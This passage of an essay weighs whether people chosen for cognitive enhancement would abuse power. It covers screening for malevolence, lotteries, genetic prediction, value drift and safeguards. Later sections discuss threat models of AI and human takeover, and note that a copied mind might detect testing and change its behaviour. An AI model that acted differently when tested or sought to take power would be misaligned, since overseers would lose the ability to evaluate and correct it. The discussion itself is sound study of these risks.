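A leader can also bind himself in advance, by giving other people the power to stop him or by making it harder to go back on his decisions. He doesn't need to feel humble to do this. Gorbachev reached an agreement with his colleagues on Eastern Europe in advance partly to protect his own position, and Mandela obeyed court orders that he plainly resented.

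In the second Swiss experiment, most of the leaders with extra power broke a standard they had endorsed, which suggests that a standard is weak when nobody enforces it. But they had endorsed it only by answering a question, and they might have been more likely to keep a solemn promise. Yudkowsky's prohibitions would also exist mainly in the leader's head, so they would probably work best where other people knew about them and could object.

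The historical cases suggest that binding commitments restrain leaders more than feelings of humility do. Gorbachev had the same confidence and dislike of bloodshed when he dealt with Poland and with Lithuania, but he showed much more restraint in Poland, where he had an agreement against using force, than in Lithuania, since he had no such agreement for the Soviet republics. The comparison is imperfect because he also cared more about keeping the republics. Leaders may bind themselves mainly where they expect to lose least by keeping the promise.

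A binding commitment can also push a leader towards violence. Gorbachev's public ultimatum to Lithuania made it harder for him to back down without looking weak, and the attack in Vilnius followed within days.

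## Could people be chosen for these traits before their minds are enhanced?

Binding commitments seem to restrain leaders better than feelings of humility do, but somebody would still have to decide whom to enhance. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people. The historical cases suggest also asking whether a candidate accepts correction and whether he thinks people who reject his plans still matter.

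Selectors could choose among adults or among embryos. Adults have a record of past behavior, can take tests and can refuse the procedure. An embryo has only a genome, so selectors could at best estimate its chance of developing the traits from how people with similar genes turned out. The child has no say, and it would take twenty years or more for the selectors to find out whether they had chosen well.

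### The proposal to screen for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann proposed screening people for malevolent traits before they gain great power in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They would screen heads of government, company bosses, genetically enhanced people and the first people to have their brains copied onto a computer. They focused on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The first three overlap substantially, according to *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a review that pooled earlier studies.

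The malevolent people who end up in prisons and clinics are mostly those who cannot control themselves. The standard checklist for psychopathy therefore scores impulsiveness as well as cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt. Althaus and Baumann point out that someone who is cruel but not impulsive would score lower than someone who is both, but is probably more dangerous. Such a person also has good reason to seem kind. Even experienced politicians can misjudge him, as Churchill did when he said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin."

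Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that a clever person cannot manipulate. One possibility is a brain scan that detects pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of someone in pain. No such test is ready for use, and researchers would probably have to develop it on diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who avoid diagnosis. The main benefit would be public agreement about who has these traits. Many people were suspicious of Hitler and Stalin early on, but without objective evidence an accusation sounds like slander, and making one can be dangerous.

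*What is malevolence*, a later essay that develops the idea, estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect about 2 percent of the population or more. In one study of over 37,000 people, more than 16 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer too. The essay treats malevolence as a matter of degree, so a person can do generous things out of real concern and still be highly malevolent. *Reimagining malevolence*, another essay, recommends looking for combinations of moderate traits as well as extreme scores on a single trait.

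### How well tests, records and colleagues predict

Most of the evidence on choosing adults comes from employers, who see only how the people they hired turned out, so researchers correct statistically for the rejected applicants. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses flaws in earlier reviews' corrections that had made many methods look better than they were. *New study providing updated validity estimates*, a vendor's summary of the revised figures, gives a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. Integrity tests, which ask about honesty and rule-breaking, correlate at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences in job performance between people. The results also vary a good deal from study to study.

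Doing a job well is different from not abusing power. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on that work, stresses that a test should match the specific behaviour it is meant to predict. It is very hard to check whether a test predicts abuse of great power, because few people ever hold such power and hardly any of them took a test first. The money games described earlier are a weak substitute, and in the Swiss one a high honesty score did not protect people from the effect of more power.

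Questionnaires are also easy to fake. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a review of twenty studies that tested the same people twice, once when the result mattered to them and once when it didn't. Their scores were moderately better when it mattered. If everyone exaggerated equally, the ranking would stay the same, but *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that only 32 percent of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. Those who exaggerate move up the ranking, which *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* lists among the main harms of faking.

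Statistical corrections for faking help only partly. Most assume that everyone who fakes does so in the same way, though *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* tries to relax that assumption. Simply warning applicants against faking may help more. *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (Feeney, Goffin and colleagues, 2023) notes that warnings can cut faking by up to half, but can also annoy honest applicants. All these figures come from people who wanted a job or a university place. A chance to become far more intelligent than anyone alive would be a much stronger reason to lie.

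Colleagues and records are harder to manipulate. For a top-secret security clearance, investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and read medical files, and candidates for enhancement could hardly object to similar checks. But Althaus and Baumann warn that a malevolent person may have charmed his colleagues or may bribe them. Records can also mislead, as they did Mugabe's and Abiy's admirers, who looked mostly at how the two men had treated people other than their later victims. Investigators would therefore learn more from subordinates, rivals and former opponents, whom the candidate had less reason to please, than from referees he chose himself.

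### The fanatic who passes

A screen for malevolence could let through the people the sceptics worry about. A sincere fanatic may be honest, modest and gentle with his friends, and take no pleasure in anyone's pain, yet be convinced that a whole class of people must be got rid of. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* therefore treats malevolence and fanaticism as separate dangers.

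Althaus and Baumann partly anticipated this problem. They cite studies in which people with dark traits were more likely to support political violence, so screening for those traits would also exclude some fanatics. They also argue that leaders can make the same ideology more or less deadly, and contrast Stalin with Khrushchev and Gorbachev. But they accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. Kim's figures on exclusionary ideology are consistent with this.

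Selectors could ask candidates about their beliefs directly. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries that asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. Between 11 and 14 percent of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan said yes, confirmed in a separate answer that the punishment should last forever, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. The rates in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were between 19 and 25 percent. These people had no reason to hide their views, but a candidate for enhancement would quickly work out which answer the selectors wanted.

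Past conduct is better evidence here too. The same essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong conviction using the example of Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence and built coalitions across racial lines. Selectors could look for occasions when candidates publicly changed their minds or worked with people their own side despised. Years of such conduct are hard to fake, although an ambitious person who knew the criteria early enough might try.

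### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for enhancement, and 200 of them would abuse the power it gave them. One test correctly identifies 80 percent of the would-be abusers and 80 percent of the harmless applicants. A second test is equally accurate for the harmless applicants, but it identifies only 40 percent of the would-be abusers because many of them have learned to fake it. These numbers are invented.

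| | No test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers who pass | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Others who pass | 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Abusers as a share of those who pass | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| Chance that a group of ten includes at least one | 89% | 45% | 82% |

With the better test, each person who passes has a 94.1 percent chance of being harmless. If ten people pass, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.941 to the tenth power, or about 55 percent, which leaves about a 45 percent chance that at least one is not.

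The better test is also better than anything employers have. Its results would correlate with later abuse at about 0.51, compared with about 0.19 for the weaker test. The integrity tests fall between them at 0.31, but that figure is for ordinary job performance, and researchers calculate it differently.

Requiring candidates to pass two tests of the better kind would cut the share of abusers to about 1.5 percent. A group of ten would then have a 14 percent chance of including at least one. These figures hold only if the tests fail independently, and they may not, because a person who can charm an interviewer has probably charmed his former colleagues too.

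Brain emulation would let selectors choose one person with the better test and make ten copies. The chance of including an abuser would then be only 6 percent, but if the person chosen were an abuser, all ten copies would be too, and none of them would be likely to stop the others.

### Drawing lots among those who pass

Selection may also affect the winners. Someone who has beaten thousands of rivals for the chance to become a superior being could easily conclude that he deserved it. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a lottery reduces this effect.

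They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave them thirty general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the best scorer became leader. In another third, a lottery among the top three scorers decided the leader, and in the rest, a lottery among all six did. Leaders then divided money in a version of the Swiss game. A leader could give everyone 210 points, or take 220 and leave each follower 190. The two selfish options gave the leader 270 and each follower 130, or the leader 370 and each follower 10. Leaders counted as overconfident if they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

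| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | Other leaders who did | All leaders who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The first column gives the counts that Berger and colleagues report, and the totals follow from their regression. They emphasise that the lottery among the top three made overconfident leaders much less selfish. But the other leaders were more selfish under that system, so the total hardly changed. They call the finding about the other leaders inconclusive and leave it to later research. For anyone choosing people to enhance, that finding matters as much as the one they emphasise, unless nearly all the candidates are overconfident, which is possible given who would volunteer.

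The groups were small, and students made the decision in a few minutes. Berger and colleagues warn that real leaders may react differently. The lottery also selected less competent leaders. Leaders drawn by lot from the top three scorers answered about three and a half more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about seven more for leaders chosen for having the best score.

Lotteries have another advantage that does not depend on psychology. In 1718 the University of Basel began choosing professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three, because powerful families had been corrupting the appointments. A lottery among everyone who passes a screen would similarly make the final choice harder to rig. Candidates would also gain nothing by exaggerating beyond the pass mark. But abusers who pass the screen would be as likely to win as anyone else in the draw.

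### What genes can tell

In twin studies, genetic differences account for roughly 40 percent of the variation between people in agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative, and around half of the variation in antisocial behaviour. These percentages describe variation across a population, so they do not mean that anyone can read a person's character from DNA.

Researchers try to predict personality from DNA with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2025 Ted Schwaba and colleagues released a preprint on the five main personality traits, including agreeableness, with data from 611,000 to 1.14 million people per trait. Common variants accounted for 4.8 to 9.3 percent of the measured differences, depending on the trait. Rare variants, combinations of genes and unreliable questionnaires may explain much of the gap between these figures and the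 higher estimates from twin studies. If combinations matter a lot, larger samples alone will not close the gap, because an ordinary score only adds up separate effects.

Anyone choosing among embryos also needs a score that predicts differences between siblings. Scores for years of education predict these much less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect family background. Schwaba and colleagues found little sign of that problem for personality. The effects they measured are small but seem to be real.

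Suppose a score captured 5 percent of the differences in agreeableness, which is probably better than current scores manage. The expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would be

1.54 × √0.05 / √2 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

Here 1.54 is how far the best of ten random draws lies above the average, and dividing by √2 allows for siblings being more alike than strangers. Selection would move a child expected to be at the 50th percentile for agreeableness to about the 60th. Many couples get far fewer than ten usable embryos, so their gain would be smaller.

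Althaus and Baumann are more interested in preventing extreme cases, for example by rejecting embryos whose scores for dark traits are above the 99th percentile. If a score captured only 5 percent of the differences between people in a trait, rejecting the top 1 percent of scores would rule out only about 4 percent of the embryos that would have become people in the top 1 percent for that trait. About 96 percent of the rejected embryos would not have become such people.

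Prediction is better for externalising, a group of tendencies that includes attention problems, drug use and risk-taking. A 2021 study of about 1.5 million people produced a score that accounted for roughly a tenth of the differences between people on a combined measure of these tendencies. But externalising is mostly impulsiveness, so the score would tend to miss the patient, calculating person whom Althaus and Baumann fear most.

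Selecting for intelligence would not solve the problem either, because intelligence is almost unrelated to agreeableness and to the dark traits. Antisocial behaviour is somewhat less common among more intelligent people, but that may be partly because they have better options and avoid getting caught. The philosopher Mark Walker told Gizmodo, in *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, that people with raised intelligence might become supremely self-confident, but that raising intelligence might work if self-reflection and modesty rose too. American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight have offered parents embryo scores for intelligence since 2025, but no useful genetic score for modesty is available. If parents choose what to select for, intelligence may increase much faster than character improves.

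Clinics today can test embryos for single-gene diseases and missing chromosomes, and can rank a few embryos using scores that weakly predict other traits. They cannot produce a child who is reliably kind, let alone one who would refuse an order to shoot. Iterated embryo selection might do more. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. Nobody has done this with human embryos. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement, and they warn that shifting personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. Too much trust, for instance, makes people easy to exploit.

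### Who chooses, and whether they choose conscience

Any test for bad character gives power to the people who run it, so someone would have to screen them too. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a government could falsely label its opponents as psychopaths, and that dominant groups could use genetic selection to entrench themselves.

The best reply is to keep the test narrow. Most moral traditions agree that sadists should not have great power, and a rule that excludes only extreme cases gives the selectors less discretion than a list of ideal traits. Several independent bodies could each hold a veto, and rejected candidates could appeal. But a rule against sadism misses fanatics. To exclude them, somebody would have to judge which beliefs are fanatical, and politicians would fight over that judgement.

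Another danger is that selectors looking for people with a conscience might choose obedient people instead. Althaus and Baumann worry about a regime that breeds out rebellion by labelling it "antisocial tendencies". Even agreeableness may be the wrong trait to select for. In 2015 Laurent Bègue and colleagues reported on people who had taken part in a fake game show, where a host told them to give another contestant what they believed were electric shocks. The more agreeable and conscientious participants tended to give stronger shocks. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since refusing meant being rude to the host.

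A criminal record check would have excluded Mandela, who had been convicted of sabotage, and a test of respect for authority might have excluded General Xu Qinxian, who refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Selectors could instead look for times when a candidate made a real sacrifice by defying somebody powerful to protect people outside their own group. The requirement to protect outsiders matters because Aung San Suu Kyi defied Myanmar's generals for decades and still defended the country against the charge of genocide. Few people have ever faced such a choice, though, so this criterion would leave a very short list of candidates.

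The third objection is that work on institutions would do more good. Althaus and Baumann accept that democracy and the separation of powers already exist partly to keep the wrong people from gaining too much power. They answer that tens of millions of people work on such institutions, while hardly anyone works on better tests of character. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It says that work on malevolent actors could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority problems.

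In the invented example, an institutional safeguard such as a voting rule reduces the risk far more than doubling the share of would-be abusers that the test catches. With the better test, a group of ten has a 45 percent chance of including someone who would abuse power, and if any member can act alone, that is also the chance of disaster. With the weaker test, if six of the ten must agree before the group does anything dangerous, the chance that at least six are would-be abusers is only about 0.2 percent.

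That calculation assumes that the abusers can't deceive, recruit or frighten the other members, and that nobody can bypass the vote, as Mugabe bypassed his army command with the Fifth Brigade. Screening has some value even in a well-designed group, because it leaves fewer members who would try any of this and more who would notice and stop them.

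## Would the traits survive enhancement?

Selectors can examine a person's mind only before enhancement, and the mind that later holds power will be different. Value drift, an unplanned change in what someone cares about, could undo even a very good selection. Nobody has enhanced a human mind far beyond the present range, so there is no direct evidence of how much its values would change. But each of the four explanations of restraint depends on something that enhancement might alter.

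### Courts, rivals and costs

In the earlier invented example of a leader facing a crowd, an order to shoot that his soldiers obeyed was worth 50 to him, after subtracting for the risk of removal, foreign punishment and lost trade. Suppose enhancement helps him outmanoeuvre courts and rivals, which cuts his chance of removal from one in ten to one in fifty. Suppose also that machines do most of the country's work, which cuts his economic loss from 15 to 5. The order is now worth 100 − 4 − 15 − 5 = 76 to him, so the aversion to killing needed to stop him would have to be about 50% stronger than before.

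Enhancement might also reduce what a leader gains from violence, because someone who can devise a good compromise needs soldiers less. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, makes the related point that a person who already rules the world amid great abundance has less practical reason to mistreat anyone. But a ruler who could persuade any crowd would be dangerous in another way, because nobody could effectively oppose him.

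Intelligence alone probably wouldn't free a leader from these constraints. Mugabe needed a loyal brigade to bypass his own army command. A leader who could outargue every judge would still need police willing to ignore court rulings.

### What replaces a soldier's refusal to fire

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Soldiers can also refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Where states need their citizens less, as when they live on oil revenue, rulers have less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make states less dependent on their citizens in all these ways, even if nobody seizes power suddenly. Automated forces need not share a soldier's reluctance to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could let a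 government break up protests before they grew. The argument applies equally to an enhanced person who commanded such machines.

Being needed by their rulers has been poor protection for people against mass killing. Stalin and Mao depended on their people's labour far more than an oil monarchy does, and both were responsible for millions of deaths. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies run by humans have committed atrocities. They argue that these systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but this did not help the people who died before the collapse.

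Refusal by individuals has a somewhat better record. It failed in Beijing but helped prevent a massacre in Leipzig. It works partly because an order has to pass through many people. If an order to fire needs the cooperation of twenty colonels, and each independently has a one in ten chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Twenty machines running one program, or twenty copies of one officer, would all obey or all refuse, so the chance of complete obedience would be 90 percent. The true difference is smaller because real colonels watch one another and so don't decide independently.

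Engineers could program the machines to refuse any order to attack unarmed people, but this safeguard would depend on the people able to rewrite the program. Alternatively, a law could require human crews for lethal weapons, or divide control among people who answer to different institutions. American missile crews already work in pairs so that no single officer can launch, but this doesn't guard against a rogue president, who can order a launch alone. Nobody has tested any such system against a person much cleverer than its designers.

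### Pluralism after enhancement

Whether moral pluralism would survive enhancement may depend partly on whether it is true. If Berlin was right that real goods conflict and no formula ranks them, a more intelligent person should see the conflicts more clearly. If he was wrong, an enhanced person might find such a formula and lose one reason to hesitate.

The person might also come to believe in a false formula. *ricraz's Shortform* suggests that ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about others' welfare, can merge into something much more like a single utilitarian goal. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare, which is a kind of inclusion, but may accept killing some people to benefit others.

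A philosophical argument could have a similar effect. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave us moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we have little reason to trust them. Dale and Saad warn in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values and might change an AI's values. Philosophers have discussed these arguments for decades and mostly gone on behaving as before, which is mildly reassuring. But an enhanced person might act on the conclusion or find a stronger argument.

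Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, is more hopeful. He argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks and that even values depend on understanding, so more brainpower should help with all of them. In his companion post on the dangers of enhancement, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he adds that wisdom and deep cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how things seem to someone else, also need high levels of other traits that nobody has identified, and that it takes a lot of extra intelligence to make up for a lack of them. Raising intelligence alone could therefore produce a person who reasons brilliantly but understands other people only moderately well.

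Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein and von Neumann as their two benchmarks for intelligence. Einstein spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons, while von Neumann, by several accounts, argued around 1950 for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Two cases prove little, but both men were highly intelligent and evidently still disagreed about whose lives a state may sacrifice.

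Enhancement threatens political pluralism in a different way, because it creates a new group. An enhanced person might treat other enhanced people as equals and everyone else as a problem to manage, while remaining as kind as before to the people he regards as his own.

### Humility in someone who is usually right

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would know when their ideas will work. Such researchers would have little reason to doubt their own judgement on technical questions.

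This weakens the case for fixed prohibitions. The earlier example assumed that a leader would wrongly approve killing in a tenth of the cases where it was unjustified. If enhancement cut that error rate to one in a thousand, he would wrongly approve about 0.1 killings on average across the same hundred situations, and rightly approve one. A rule against killing would then do more harm than good unless a wrongful killing was at least about ten times as bad as the justified one was good.

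But the error rate falls that far only if enhancement removes self-serving bias as well as ordinary mistakes. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but he thinks understanding also works against self-deception, because people find it harder to fool themselves about dangers that are concrete and near. But whether a country will be better off in ten years if its leader stays is neither a concrete question nor a near one. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a person is right 999 times in a thousand or only feels sure of it.

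Willingness to be overruled is more likely than self-doubt to survive enhancement, because it doesn't require the person to be wrong. Someone who thinks other people are entitled to settle certain questions themselves has a reason to accept their decisions even when he knows better. Selectors who want humility to last should probably look for this trait instead.

### How the method changes the danger

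In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen compares the main options. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He would stop there because every change to the process that creates humans adds risk.

| Method | Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the gain | What selectors could check before granting power | Undoing it |
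|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic change before birth | More than 50 IQ points with existing genetic scores | Twenty years of behaviour, without great power | Impossible |
| Gene editing in an adult brain | At best 2 or 3 standard deviations | The same person's conduct before and after | Probably very hard |
| Brain copied and run as software | No limit set by the size of a skull | Repeated trials on copies, and the mind's internal workings | Possible, by restoring an earlier copy |

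Genetic change before birth, which Benson-Tilsen favours, leaves the most to ordinary human development, because the child still has a human brain, parents and playmates. A simplified calculation suggests that even his target of seven standard deviations above average is not very far outside the natural range. Suppose intelligence depended on 10,000 genetic variants of equal effect, and each person had a fifty-fifty chance of having the helpful version of each. The average person would have 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. A person at his target would have 5,350, compared with 5,300 for someone at six standard deviations, a level that occurs naturally in about one in a billion people.

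There is no obvious reason the last fifty variants would destroy someone's conscience. But real variants can affect several traits at once, and the calculation leaves out the experience of growing up cleverer than every adult around. A lonely or resentful child could gradually lose that conscience for ordinary reasons. Parents or a government could also raise the child to serve them. Two decades of observation would reveal a good deal about such a person's character, but less about how he would act once nobody could stop him.

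Editing an adult's genes has a smaller effect because the brain has already developed, many of the relevant genes are no longer active, and the edits don't reach every cell. Selectors would start with someone whose record they knew, and could ask friends, rivals and subordinates whether the person had changed. They would worry mainly about side effects on mood or self-control and about how the person would react to sudden superiority. Benson-Tilsen also mentions treating adults with signalling molecules that might restore a child's capacity to learn. If that worked, the person might absorb new values as readily as a child does, though this is conjecture.

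Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger of value drift is much higher for a copied brain than for his other methods. The brain structures beneath the cortex are especially important to values, but their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. A rushed project might therefore reproduce a person's reasoning accurately before it did the same for their motives. Researchers also understand little about neural processes lasting more than about five seconds, which he thinks are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. They would have to fill many gaps by trial and error, and they might select for a copy that solved problems well rather than one that still cared about people.

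A copied brain would also be the easiest to examine. Researchers could record everything that happened inside it, repeat the same temptation a thousand times, and change one component at a time, comparing each new version with the original. But a clever copy might realise it was being tested and change its behaviour, and tempting or frightening a copy could be seriously wrong if it can suffer.

One commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that nobody knows how to make a mind, human or machine, more intelligent while preserving what it wants. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, another online essay, answers in part that people can observe their own minds and so steer how their values change, and that they should get better at this as their intelligence and introspection improve. It acknowledges that few people try. Introspection is also a doubtful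 safeguard, because the person would be using the altered mind to check whether the alteration had gone wrong.

### The dispute over human and machine takeover

In a 2018 critique of a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving Christiano, or another researcher, Carl Shulman, "the keys to the universe", and that he expected them to hand the keys back later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the critique. People sometimes quote the remark as evidence that he would trust chosen humans with almost anything.

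He was discussing a machine that imitated a human exactly and so had the same values. He said he did not know how fast this assurance would weaken as the imitation became less exact. He would still consider a copy of Christiano fairly safe if it was known to differ only in being five IQ points duller. But a copy that merely seemed human to other people could have any flaw that people can't detect. Enhancement deliberately changes a person, so his remark supports trusting an enhanced person only if we already know that their values did not change.

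Some critics think amplified humans would be worse than an indifferent machine. They argue that a machine that wanted our atoms would kill us, but a human who enjoyed domination might keep his victims alive to suffer. The surveys of sadistic and fanatical attitudes described earlier give this fear some basis. Defenders of enhancement reply that people don't seem to become crueller as they get cleverer, and that human nature includes love and guilt as well as sadism. Both could be right, because what the defenders say about the usual outcome doesn't rule out the critics' worst case.

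Davidson compares a human who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over on its own. He expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person, because developers can shape its conduct, by watching and rewarding it, far more closely than evolution or parents can shape a child's. But the fair comparison is between the humans and the AIs that would actually seize power, and he thinks AI's greater variability matters there.

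An invented example shows why. Suppose human values average 0 on a scale of goodness, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve and only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who seize it average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though AIs are better on average. Davidson argues that this picture is too simple, because the decision to seize power depends more on respect for rules and cooperation than on having good ultimate goals. An AI could lack that respect and still want good things.

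He expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and he thinks humans are likelier than AIs to act from sadism or revenge. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but calls his work a rough research note. He also acknowledges that his optimism is based on AI models trained to be helpful and honest, while future training may reward finishing tasks much more than kindness. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

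Davidson's comparison does not settle whether to enhance people, because the human in it has already decided to take over the world, while supporters of enhancement hope to choose people who never would. But if one of the chosen people did seize power, either the screening would have failed or the person would have changed, and Davidson's grim picture of such people would be relevant.

### Safeguards for an enhanced group

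Raising intelligence slowly, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, gives other people time to notice drift, but only if they compare each test result with the person's original one. Suppose each of ten steps makes someone more callous by 0.3 standard deviations, and the test detects only changes of 0.5 or more. Comparing each result with the original would reveal the change at the second step, whereas comparing it with the previous result would never reveal it, even after the person had moved three standard deviations. The historical cases offer no direct evidence for this safeguard. Gradual enhancement also takes time, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* envisages enhanced researchers working on AI alignment for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such people could win a race against AI companies, so they propose shutting the companies down first.

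Enhancing many people would give each of them rivals, and Gates and Aydin's results on executive constraints support this. But van der Maat's findings on elite rivalry suggest that members of the enhanced group would need a safe way to lose a power struggle. They would also have to be different people rather than copies of one person. *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents rather than the state should choose their children's genomes, with some exceptions. That would probably produce more variety than a government programme, though it would also make screening for character harder. A group of good people may also fail to act well. In an example from Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano, good people each carry out one small step of a calculation that none of them understands, so they can't tell whether the result will be used for good or evil.

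Unenhanced overseers with a veto would face the same difficulty. They can't judge a plan they don't understand, and someone much cleverer could present a harmful plan as harmless. A formal veto can also fall out of use. David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. The overseers would do better with a narrow question that ordinary people can answer, such as whether a plan involves detaining anyone or cutting off anyone's food. It would also help to require their active agreement before anything could go ahead. The courts' record on presidential term limits gives vetoes only weak historical support.

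Fixed terms have the best record of the five safeguards, since most presidents have kept to them, willingly or not. But an enhanced person who left office would keep the enhanced mind, whereas a president gives up the army and the police. A term limit would have to take away whatever else made that mind powerful, such as money, staff or control of machines. For a copied brain, this might mean limiting access to computers. Since a person who exists as software can't live without a computer, other people would have to guarantee enough computing power for an ordinary life.

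Gorbachev's agreement with the Politburo held partly because other people had joined it, which gives some support for making commitments before enhancement. Applying this to a changed mind is conjecture. An enhanced person might regard his earlier promises as we regard a promise made at the age of six, and he would be very good at finding loopholes. The commitment should therefore give other people control of something he needs, and it should do so before the first step of enhancement, while they can still understand the terms as well as he does.
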